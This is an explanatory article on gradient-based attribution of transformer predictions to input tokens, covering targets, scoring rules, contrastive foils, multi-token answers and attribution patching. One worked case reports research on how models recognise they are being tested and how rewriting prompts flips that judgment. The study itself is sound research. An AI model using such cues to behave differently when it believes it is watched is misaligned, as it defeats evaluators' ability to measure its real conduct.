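# Gradient-based attribution of transformer language model predictions to input tokens

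## What a token attribution is and what is needed to compute one

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, called a token. A token attribution is a list of scores, one for each token in the input, that measure how much that token mattered to one particular output. Gradient-based attribution computes these scores by using calculus to measure how the output would respond to very small changes in the numbers that represent the input. Developers use the scores to work out why a classifier mislabelled a review, or which line of a prompt led to a bad answer. The calculation takes little compute and standard software can do it, but researchers have argued for about a decade over whether the scores can be trusted.

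### From text to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Before a transformer can process text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. For example, the Llama 2 model's tokenizer can split "Palm" into "Pal" and "m", according to *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a tutorial for the open-source attribution library Captum.

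The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores an embedding for each one, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. It first replaces each input token with its embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to these vectors. In each layer, an attention block computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current vector. This is how information moves from one token to another. A feed-forward block then transforms each vector separately and adds the result to that vector.

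Before each block, modern models apply layer normalization, which rescales a vector $z$ to a standard size:

$$\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $z$, while $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned in training. Doubling every number in $z$ barely changes the result, so the block that follows receives the vector's direction but almost no information about its length. Llama 2 and many other models use a variant that does not subtract the mean.

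After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. The products are the logits, the raw scores for the candidate next tokens. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_w = \frac{\exp(s_w)}{\sum_v \exp(s_v)}$$

where $s_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so a logit has no absolute scale.

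An attribution starts from the target, a single number chosen to be explained. When a transformer classifies reviews, the target can be the logit for a label if the model was trained to output one logit per label, or the logit for a word such as "Negative" if a general model is prompted instead. Huang and Chan (2026) use the prompting approach with the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

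### Gradients and backpropagation

Take the review "I hate the movie", and let the target be the logit for "negative". Suppose that raising the first number in the embedding of "hate" by 0.01, with everything else fixed, raises the logit from 2.30 to 2.32. The logit moves about twice as far as the number does, so the derivative of the target with respect to that number is about 2. The gradient is the collection of all such derivatives, one for every number in every embedding. It supplies a straight-line approximation to the model around the actual input:

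$$f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\approx f(\mathbf{x})+\nabla f(\mathbf{x})\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ stands for all the embeddings together and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ for a small change to them. How small the change has to be depends on how sharply the model curves near that input, and the gradient alone gives no information about that.

Changing the numbers one at a time would be hopelessly slow. A twenty-token review has 81,920 of them in a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, and each would need its own run. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers also use to train neural networks, gets all the derivatives together. A forward pass runs the model as usual and keeps the intermediate results. A backward pass then starts at the target and works towards the input, applying the chain rule at each layer:

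$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{X}^{l-1}}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{X}^{l}}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{X}^{l}}{\partial \mathbf{X}^{l-1}}$$

where $\mathbf{X}^{l}$ holds the vectors after layer $l$ and $\mathbf{X}^{0}$ holds the embeddings. In training, the same procedure supplies derivatives for the model's weights, which an optimiser then adjusts. In attribution the weights stay as they are. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that the whole thing takes one line of code in a framework such as TensorFlow.

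The backward pass stops at the embeddings because tokens are discrete. Entries 5,000 and 5,001 of a vocabulary may be unrelated words with nothing between them, so a token can't be changed by a tiny amount. An embedding can, so *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes gradients at the output of the embedding lookup and then combines the values for each token. The changed embedding will generally match no word in the vocabulary, so a gradient describes how the model responds to inputs that no text could produce.

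Computing gradients also requires access to the model's weights. Someone who can use a model only through a chat window cannot compute its gradients, which is one reason published studies often use open models such as Llama and Mistral.

### From pictures to movie reviews

The technique came to text from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to know which pixels had led a network to put a picture in a class. They began with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, so they used its linear approximation at the given picture and treated the derivatives of the score as the weights. For each pixel they kept the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels, and they called the result a saliency map. They credited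 Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar technique.

The maps indicated where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues turned them into bounding boxes and entered a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs, using a network trained without object positions. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with positions.

The following year Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, applied the method to film reviews from IMDB. They differentiated a slightly different target, the training loss computed as if the opposite of the network's prediction were the true label. They then used the sentences with large scores as an automatic summary of the review.

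*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) tested such summaries by training a separate, simpler classifier on full reviews and then giving it only the extracted sentences. The classifier was correct on 83.04% of full reviews, 82.84% of extracts containing at most a fifth of the sentences, and 73.20% of random extracts of the same length. These results show that the high-scoring sentences carried the reviewer's opinion, but they are weaker evidence about what the original network relied on, because a different classifier made the predictions.

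In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), Li, Chen and colleagues computed derivatives for individual words in three recurrent networks, the kind of language model that transformers later replaced. The word "hate" in "I hate the movie" had a high score in all three.

### Reading the scores

An attribution for that review might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the target is again the logit for "negative".

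| Token | I | hate | the | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

If the method gives signed scores, the table means that, for this model and this review, "hate" pushed the logit up far more than any other token did and "movie" pulled it down a little. Deleting "hate" would not necessarily lower the logit by 2.4, because a derivative describes small changes and a deletion is a large one. The scores also do not show how the model treats "hate" in other reviews, or how words such as "not" and "good" work together. Bastings and Filippova, who argue for such scores, concede that a bag of per-token weights counts as an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

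Even the narrow reading can be wrong. Li and colleagues extended their sentence to "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simplest of their networks correctly classified it as very negative, but the derivatives highlighted only the second clause. When they gave the network that clause alone, it predicted "positive" with high confidence, so it must have used "I hate the movie" to classify the full sentence. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation where a model is highly nonlinear.

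The two main alternatives to gradients for scoring tokens are deletion and attention. Deletion-based methods remove or blank out a token, run the model again and record how far the target falls. They need no access to the model's weights, but a text of $n$ tokens takes $n+1$ forward passes, and the altered text may be so unlike the training data that the target falls for that reason. They can also miss tokens when either of two is enough for the prediction. In an example from the Captum tutorial, a model predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast, so if the text states both facts, removing one changes nothing. LIME and SHAP, two popular related methods, vary many tokens in combination, which takes more computation. Attention-based methods use attention weights directly and need only one forward pass. However, those weights describe a single step in the middle of the computation,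 when each vector may already hold information from several tokens. Bastings and Filippova saw no compelling reason to use them for token attribution, and Huang and Chan still caution that attention need not reflect contribution, although their own method combines it with gradients.

The families can disagree badly on a single sentence. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, a software library for comparing attribution methods, scored the review "Great movie for a great nap!" with a transformer trained to detect sentiment. These are some of their scores for the label "positive":

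| Token | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| movie | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| for | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| great | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| nap | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.00 | 0.17 |
| ! | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The plain gradient ranks "nap" first, while SHAP ranks it last. Attanasio and colleagues call the model's prediction negative in their discussion, but their printed output gives "positive" a probability of 0.92. They trusted the SHAP scores most because of their results in deletion tests, and concluded that the word "great" sways this model regardless of context.

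### Faithfulness and plausibility

A human reader would probably prefer the plain gradient here, since "nap" is the word that gives the joke away, but the model's prediction doesn't seem to reflect the joke. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it dangerous to confuse them. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind.

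So nobody can check faithfulness by judging whether a heat map looks sensible. An accurate check would require already knowing how the model reached its answer, in which case the heat map would be unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out testing faithfulness by measuring whether users perform better with explanations. In their fictional counterexample, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, although the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers.

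Strange-looking scores are also hard to judge. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, a 2025 study of text classifiers, lists the top-scoring token in several negative reviews under integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path. The top token is "idiot" in one review, with a score of 2.041, and "One" in another, with 4.842. The Captum tutorial applies the same method to a Llama 2 model completing a sentence about the hobbies of Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, and "lives" gets the highest score. The method may have failed in these cases, or the models may really depend on such words, and it takes an experiment on the model to find out which.

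Jacovi and Goldberg add that any heat map rests on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. They do not endorse this assumption. They also expect no method to be faithful on every input, because any explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, leaving something out, and will differ from it on some inputs. They ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and to determine whether that is enough to be useful.

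For debugging, an attribution may only need to suggest where to look. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) accept that most of these methods do not causally predict what a model will do, and offer gradient scores as hints. In one of their scenarios, a restaurant app built on Google's Gemma model recommends quiche to a customer who cannot eat eggs. The developer computes scores for the sentences of the prompt, and a line in one of its worked examples stands out. That line correctly notes that onion soup contains onions, which the customer in the example dislikes, but the next line recommends the soup anyway, apparently through a copying error. The developer finds the mistake by reading on from the highlighted line, corrects it, and reruns the prompt to see whether the advice improves.

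## Choosing the output to explain and reducing each gradient to one score

Anyone who computes gradient scores must first choose a target, which is the output to explain, and a way to reduce each token's derivatives to one score. Each token may have several thousand derivatives. Software libraries have defaults for both choices, so people can make them without noticing, even though a different choice can change which token scores highest.

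### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

Suppose a model predicts "barking" as the next token. The obvious outputs to explain are that token's logit, probability, and log probability. The logit is the simplest, but an input token can get a high score for raising every logit equally, which doesn't change any probability.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the logit gradients but not the probabilities. Two training runs could therefore produce equivalent classifiers whose logit-based heat maps are very different. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by modifying an image classifier. The added term depends on one corner of a late layer, and it badly distorts the heat maps computed from logits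 but doesn't change those computed from probabilities.

Probabilities have a different drawback, which is that their gradients nearly vanish when the model is confident. With only two candidate outputs, A and B, the size of this effect is easy to derive. Let $d = s_A - s_B$ be the difference between their logits. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{s_A}$ gives

$$p_A=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

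and differentiating with respect to $d$ gives

$$\frac{dp_A}{dd}=\frac{e^{-d}}{(1+e^{-d})^2}=p_A(1-p_A).$$

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the embeddings is

$$\nabla p_A = p_A(1-p_A)\,\nabla d.$$

The factor $p_A(1-p_A)$ is 0.25 when $p_A$ is 0.5 and 0.0099 when $p_A$ is 0.99. Because it is the same for every token in the input, the probability and the logit difference rank the tokens identically if the scores come from a single gradient. Only the size of the scores differs. The log-probability, whose factor is $1-p_A$, also gives the same ranking. Size still matters when heat maps of several reviews share one colour scale, because the confident predictions will look almost blank.

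The factor no longer cancels when a method averages gradients taken at several points, such as noisy copies of the input or steps along a path, because $p_A$ differs from point to point. Here is an invented case with two noisy copies and two tokens, each with a one-number embedding:

| | $p_A$ | Factor | Derivative of $d$, token 1 | Derivative of $d$, token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
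| Copy 2 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1 | 4 |

Averaging the derivatives of $d$ gives 1.5 for token 1 and 2.5 for token 2. Averaging the derivatives of $p_A$ gives 0.255 and 0.145, which reverses the order because the undecided copy now has about 25 times the weight of the confident one.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, compared how integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path, ranks prompt tokens for the same output token's logit, log-probability and probability. The rankings had a correlation of 0.57 for the logit and log-probability and 0.62 for the logit and probability, where 1 would mean identical order. The correlation was only 0.47 for the log-probability and probability, although their gradients at any single point differ only by a common factor. The figures come from 120 factual questions and one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each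 token through a selection of its subnetworks. Integrated gradients is unusually rough on such models, so ordinary transformers may show less disagreement.

A language model has a whole vocabulary of candidates, and the two-way formula then becomes a sum over the target's rivals:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t\sum_{v\neq t}p_v\,(\nabla s_t-\nabla s_v)$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same relation for heat maps of image classifiers. Explaining a probability amounts to comparing the chosen token with every other candidate, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

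### Why this word and not that one

A developer often wants to know why the model favored one token over a particular alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, call this alternative the foil and differentiate the target token's output minus the foil's. If the outputs are logits, the difference equals $\log(p_t/p_f)$, where $p_t$ and $p_f$ are the probabilities of the target and the foil, so anything that raises both logits equally has no effect on it.

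In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient scores usually favour the token just before the prediction, here "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but fits "crying" and "walking" just as well. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" favours "barking". With "walking" as the foil, "stop" does. These invented scores show the arithmetic:

| Input token | Score for "barking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
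|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| dog | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| from | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences in which one known word determines which sentence is grammatical. For example, "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves" rules out "herself". They scored each method by averaging the inverse of the rank it gave the decisive word, so a perfect score is 1. For this kind of sentence, adding a foil in GPT-2 raised the score for gradient times input from 0.497 to 0.860. Ranking the words at random scored 0.741, which is high because the sentences are short, so gradient times input without a foil did worse than chance.

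The gains were uneven. The foil could lower the result when the decisive word came just before the prediction, as in "this mouse" against "this mice". In one set of such sentences, the result fell from 0.983 to 0.603. Ordinary scores that favour the preceding token whatever the sentence will look excellent in these cases. On GPT-Neo, a similar model, the foil slightly lowered the result for gradient times input on both kinds of pronoun sentence.

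Ten graduate students also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient times input, and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The benefit is small, and the better reason to use a foil is that it matches the question many people are asking, provided the foil is a word the model could plausibly have produced.

### From a vector to a score

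For any target, backpropagation returns a vector $\mathbf{g}$ for each token, with as many entries as the token's embedding $\mathbf{x}$. Several methods are common for reducing this vector to one number. One is to take the sum or the mean of its entries, which both rank tokens the same way because every vector has the same number of entries. Another is to take the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). A third is to take the dot product $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, which multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the embedding and adds the products.

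With three-number embeddings, made up for the purpose, the rules disagree completely:

| Token | $\mathbf{g}$ | $\mathbf{x}$ | Sum | L1 | L2 | $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hate | (3, −3, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 7 | 4.36 | 6 |
| the | (0, 0, 5) | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| movie | (2, 2, 2) | (−1, 0, −1) | 6 | 6 | 3.46 | −4 |

The sum puts "movie" first, the L2 norm puts "the" first, and the other two rules favour "hate".

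The L2 norm of a token's gradient is proportional to the largest change in the target that can result from moving the token's embedding a small, fixed distance in any direction. The L1 norm is the equivalent when each entry of the embedding may move by a small, fixed amount. Both norms measure sensitivity but have no sign, so they can't show whether a token supports or opposes the output. Yin and Neubig left norms out of their user study partly for this reason.

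The sum, the mean and the dot product all keep a sign, but the sign of a sum is hard to interpret. It shows whether the target would rise or fall if every entry of the embedding increased by the same small amount, and nothing makes that direction special. The sign of the dot product is easier to interpret because it shows whether scaling up the token's actual embedding slightly would raise or lower the target. In the table, the sum for "movie" is positive and the dot product is negative.

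Researchers can use the same method name for different rules. Yin and Neubig compute gradient times input as a dot product, and so does *ABLE* (2026), which uses the scores to compare models. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) multiplies the gradient and input entry by entry, then takes either the L2 norm or the mean of the absolute values. With the L2 norm, "movie" would score 2.83 instead of −4. The choice of rule can therefore affect the results of published comparisons of methods.

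Scoring the difference between the target and foil logits gives the same result as scoring each logit and subtracting the scores when the score is a dot product, but not when it is a norm. For example, if the gradient is (1, 0) for the target and (0, 1) for the foil, the difference between their L2 norms is 0, but the L2 norm of their difference is 1.41. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) subtracts the gradients before taking the L1 or L2 norm, as Yin and Neubig do, which is the version that answers the contrastive question.

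### Split words and special tokens

Readers usually want scores for words, but a tokenizer may split "spending" into "sp" and "ending". If these tokens have signed scores of 0.9 and −0.1, the word scores 0.8 by addition and 0.4 by averaging, so it ranks above a one-token word with a score of 0.5 only under addition. Addition suits dot products because the sum is the dot product for the whole word. Adding norms tends to favour words split into many tokens, and averaging can hide a very important token.

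The input also contains tokens that no user typed, such as those that mark the beginning of the text or separate the system's instructions from the user's message. In Nguyen's experiment, these tokens received 36% of the total absolute attribution, and the question received 25%. Much of the 36% went to the opening marker, a known "attention sink" where transformers place attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

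Some researchers leave such tokens out. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) skips punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise. This makes a heat map easier to read, but a model may depend on formatting, and rescaling the remaining scores to add up to 100% would hide how much of the total the omitted tokens received. It is safer to compute scores for every token and report the omitted tokens' share.

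### Answers with many tokens

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and each step is a separate prediction with its own gradient. The full result is a table with one row of scores for each generated token. To get a single list, the usual approach is to take the log-probability of the whole answer as the target. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$ this is a sum:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

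Miglani and colleagues use this target in Captum when the user supplies an answer, and *ABLE* computes it for each option of a multiple-choice question. Because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, a dot-product score for the whole answer equals the sum of the rows, so one backward pass is enough. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses each generated token's logit as the target and averages the rows. Averaging always ranks the prompt tokens in the same order as adding the same rows.

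Adding the rows for different outputs can hide an input's effect on each one, because positive and negative scores cancel. Miglani and colleagues scored the parts of their prompt about Dave, the lawyer in Palm Coast, for each of three hobbies, using a method that substitutes words instead of taking gradients. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to −0.07, from which readers might conclude that the city hardly matters.

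Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next one, which further complicates attribution. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir" and may deserve high scores, but they don't explain where the meaning came from. In the 120 questions, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the attribution, more than the question did. Nguyen warns against concluding from this that the prompt was unimportant. For instance, someone investigating a false statement in a summary might wrongly conclude that the source document wasn't responsible.

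One remedy is to hold the earlier output fixed and score only the prompt. For a single gradient, this means ignoring some columns of the table. For integrated gradients, it changes the path, and in Nguyen's test it replaced about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens. But the scores still leave out the prompt's influence through the earlier output, which is a serious omission when a model reasons at length before answering.

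Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a way to pass that credit back, called CAGE. They start from the full table, including the columns for generated tokens, set negative scores to zero, and divide each row by its total so that it adds up to 1. The resulting matrix $A$ describes a graph in which every generated token has weighted links to the tokens before it. The total influence along all paths is

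$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because links only ever run from earlier tokens to later ones.

Suppose a model reads two facts, writes an intermediate result, and then writes an answer. For the intermediate result, fact 1 has a score of 0.9 and fact 2 has a score of 0.1. For the answer, the direct scores are 0.1 for fact 1, 0.2 for fact 2 and 0.7 for the intermediate result. By direct scores alone, fact 2 matters more to the answer than fact 1. CAGE gives fact 1 a score of $0.1+0.7\times0.9=0.73$ and fact 2 a score of $0.2+0.7\times0.1=0.27$.

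Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with adding up the direct scores. They used five underlying scoring methods, four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and three sets of tasks that involve retrieving facts or reasoning in steps. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score and recorded how quickly the original answer became improbable. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by 11% to 16% on average depending on the set of results. The gain was sometimes very small with integrated gradients as the underlying method. On one task, CAGE lowered the average probability during deletion (lower is better) from 0.287 to 0.234 for one model but only from 0.244 to 0.241 for another.

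A second test used maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences and measured how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the score. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With integrated gradients, it improved results for two models and slightly worsened them for the other two.

CAGE makes the strong assumption that if fact 1 accounts for 90% of the intermediate result, it also deserves 90% of the credit for whatever that result contributes later, even if the later step used some other aspect of the result, such as its being a number at all. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction rather than a picture of the model's internal computation. Discarding negative scores also removes any evidence that a token worked against the answer. They argue that this step and the rescaling are both needed because the scores can otherwise explode or flip sign as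 they pass through the graph. Their results clearly support this for scores based on deletion, but for scores that multiply attention by integrated gradients, leaving out the rescaling slightly improved the result on Qwen 3 8B, from 0.351 to 0.346.

### Explaining the whole distribution

Sometimes no single token is the right thing to explain. A line of Dante can be translated in many ways, and the logit for one possible next word says little about the rest. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, work with the model's final vector $\mathbf{y}$, from which it computes all the logits as $W\mathbf{y}$. They choose a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the space of such vectors and score each input token by

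$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{y})}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}\right\rVert_2$$

with $\mathbf{v}$ held constant. This takes one backward pass, and the choice of $\mathbf{v}$ determines what the scores explain.

If $\mathbf{v}$ is the weight vector for one vocabulary token, the target is that token's logit and the score is the L2 norm of the logit's gradient. Liu and colleagues call this the Semantic Scope.

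The Fisher Scope is about the entire distribution. The natural target would be the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the altered distribution is from the original, but its gradient is always zero at the actual input, because that is where the divergence has its minimum. Liu and colleagues use its curvature instead. From the probabilities $p$ they compute the matrix

$$F=W^{\top}(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top})W$$

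and take as $\mathbf{v}$ the direction in which a small change to $\mathbf{y}$ alters the distribution most.

The Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence. Its $\mathbf{v}$ points along $\mathbf{y}$, so the target is the length of $\mathbf{y}$. Lengthening $\mathbf{y}$ without changing its direction spreads the logits further apart and makes the distribution more sharply peaked. Liu and colleagues recommend this scope for tasks such as continuing a series of numbers, where several neighbouring values are plausible.

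They tested the scores by blanking out the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets, one of English passages and the other of German–English translations. In 10 of the 12 settings, the best Scope significantly beat the better of integrated gradients and an L2 version of gradient times input. One setting was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

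The best-performing Scope was always Fisher or Temperature, which is surprising because the test is about the correct word and neither Scope uses it. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. Many of the margins were small. On the English passages with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the measure was −1.32 for the Fisher Scope, −1.28 for gradient times input and −0.26 for random choices (lower is better). Liu and colleagues also picked the best of the three Scopes for each setting from the same results they then tested for significance. This slightly favours the Scopes, because the best of three was compared with only two established methods.

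### A worked case: recognising a test

Singh and Chaudhary made most of these choices explicitly in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026). They wanted to know which parts of a prompt lead a model to conclude that it is being tested, because a model that can recognise a test might behave differently during one.

They wrapped each of 300 prompts in instructions to answer either "Evaluation" or "Deployment", and ran them through Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium. The target was the logit for "Evaluation" minus the logit for "Deployment" at the last position. A token that only encourages a one-word answer raises both logits, so it gets little credit. There was only one prediction to explain, so there were no rows to combine.

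They computed the scores using integrated gradients with 50 steps from an all-zero baseline. They multiplied the averaged gradients by the embeddings and added up the products for each token, which keeps the sign. A positive score means that the token pushed the prediction towards "Evaluation", and a negative score means that it pushed it towards "Deployment". They set the scores of their own wrapper instructions to zero because those instructions contain both answer words and were not what they wanted to study. They kept the scores for the prompt's own formatting, which turned out to be important. Finally, they pooled the scores across prompts and dropped tokens that appeared fewer than three times.

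The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini, concentrated on features such as the punctuation around multiple-choice options, and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary infer that the smaller model matches surface patterns while the larger one relies more on the prompt as a whole. This difference fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because a model could also rely on many superficial cues spread across the prompt.

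They then had a language model rewrite 200 prompts that the models had classed as evaluations, replacing words that pushed towards "Evaluation" with words that pushed the other way. The rewriting changed the answer for 59.5% of prompts with Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% with Phi-3 Medium. This suggests that the scores are useful, but measuring how much they contributed would require a comparison with equally extensive rewriting that ignored them. Because the instructions asked the models whether they were being tested, the scores explain their answers to that question and may not show what would make them suspect a test without being asked.

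## The plain gradient and gradient times input

The two simplest gradient methods each take a single backward pass. For a target $f$ and a token with embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$, the plain gradient score $S_i$ is the size of the gradient, and the gradient times input score $C_i$ is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

$$S_i=\lVert\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f(\mathbf{x})\rVert\qquad\qquad C_i=\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{x}_i$$

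$S_i$ measures sensitivity, while $C_i$ is meant to measure how much the embedding contributed to the target. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses either the L1 norm or the squared L2 norm of the gradient for $S_i$. Both are sums over the gradient's components, so adding the scores of a word's tokens gives a score for the word.

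The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the text into tokens, look up their embeddings, and set the software to record derivatives with respect to them.
2. Run the model forward, with dropout and any other training-time randomness turned off, and compute the target.
3. Run the backward pass from the target to the embeddings, which returns one gradient vector per token.
4. Take the norm of each vector, or its dot product with the token's embedding.

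Both methods need one forward and one backward pass, however many tokens there are. If the software skips the derivatives for the model's weights, the backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass. But the intermediate results kept for the backward pass can fill a graphics card's memory on a long prompt. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) suggest checkpointing, which stores only some of those results and recomputes the others, but requires a second forward pass.

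### What the dot product estimates

Gradient times input follows from the straight-line approximation to the model. Suppose that removing a token means replacing its embedding with zeros, which is a change of $-\mathbf{x}_i$. The approximation then gives

$$f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}\text{ with }\mathbf{x}_i=\mathbf{0})\;\approx\;\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{x}_i$$

so the score estimates how far the target would fall without the token. For a linear model $f(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_i+b$ the estimate is exact. The gradient for token $i$ is $\mathbf{w}_i$, zeroing the embedding lowers the target by exactly $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_i$, and the scores of all the tokens add up to $f(\mathbf{x})-b$.

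In a transformer the estimate can be far off, because zeroing a whole embedding is a large change. Zeroing an embedding also differs from deleting the token, which shortens the text and moves every later token one position earlier.

Researchers apply the same calculation to parts of the model's interior, under the name attribution patching. The exact version, activation patching, runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's output from the second run into the first, and records the change in the target. With $N$ components it takes $N$ such interventions. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{a}'$ are the component's outputs on the two prompts, attribution patching estimates the change as

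$$(\mathbf{a}'-\mathbf{a})\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}f$$

and *AtP* (2024) puts the cost for all components together at two forward passes and one backward pass. With $\mathbf{a}'$ set to zero, the formula is gradient times input with the sign reversed.

Attribution patching can be checked against exact answers, so work on it shows how the approximation fails in real models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a dominant part, which comes from the curvature of the model and grows with the square of the change, and a smaller remainder. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components account for 80% of the error in GPT-2. The components with large errors on one set of prompts also tended to have them on another, so measuring those few exactly can correct much of the error. This correction doesn't carry over to token scores,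 because each new text has different tokens. But a user can remove the highest-scoring tokens one at a time and check whether the target falls.

### Ripples and plateaus

A function of one number is enough to show how badly the approximation can do. Take $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$, which is a straight line with a small ripple on it, and let the input be $x=1$. The derivative is $f'(x)=1+5\cos(50x)$, which is about 5.8 at that point, so gradient times input is also about 5.8. Setting the input to zero would lower the function by only $f(1)-f(0)\approx0.97$. The score is six times too large, and moving the input slightly changes it completely:

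| $x$ | $f(x)$ | $f'(x)$ | $f'(x)\cdot x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.97 | 5.82 | 5.82 |
| 1.03 | 1.12 | 2.65 | 2.73 |
| 1.06 | 1.10 | −3.59 | −3.81 |

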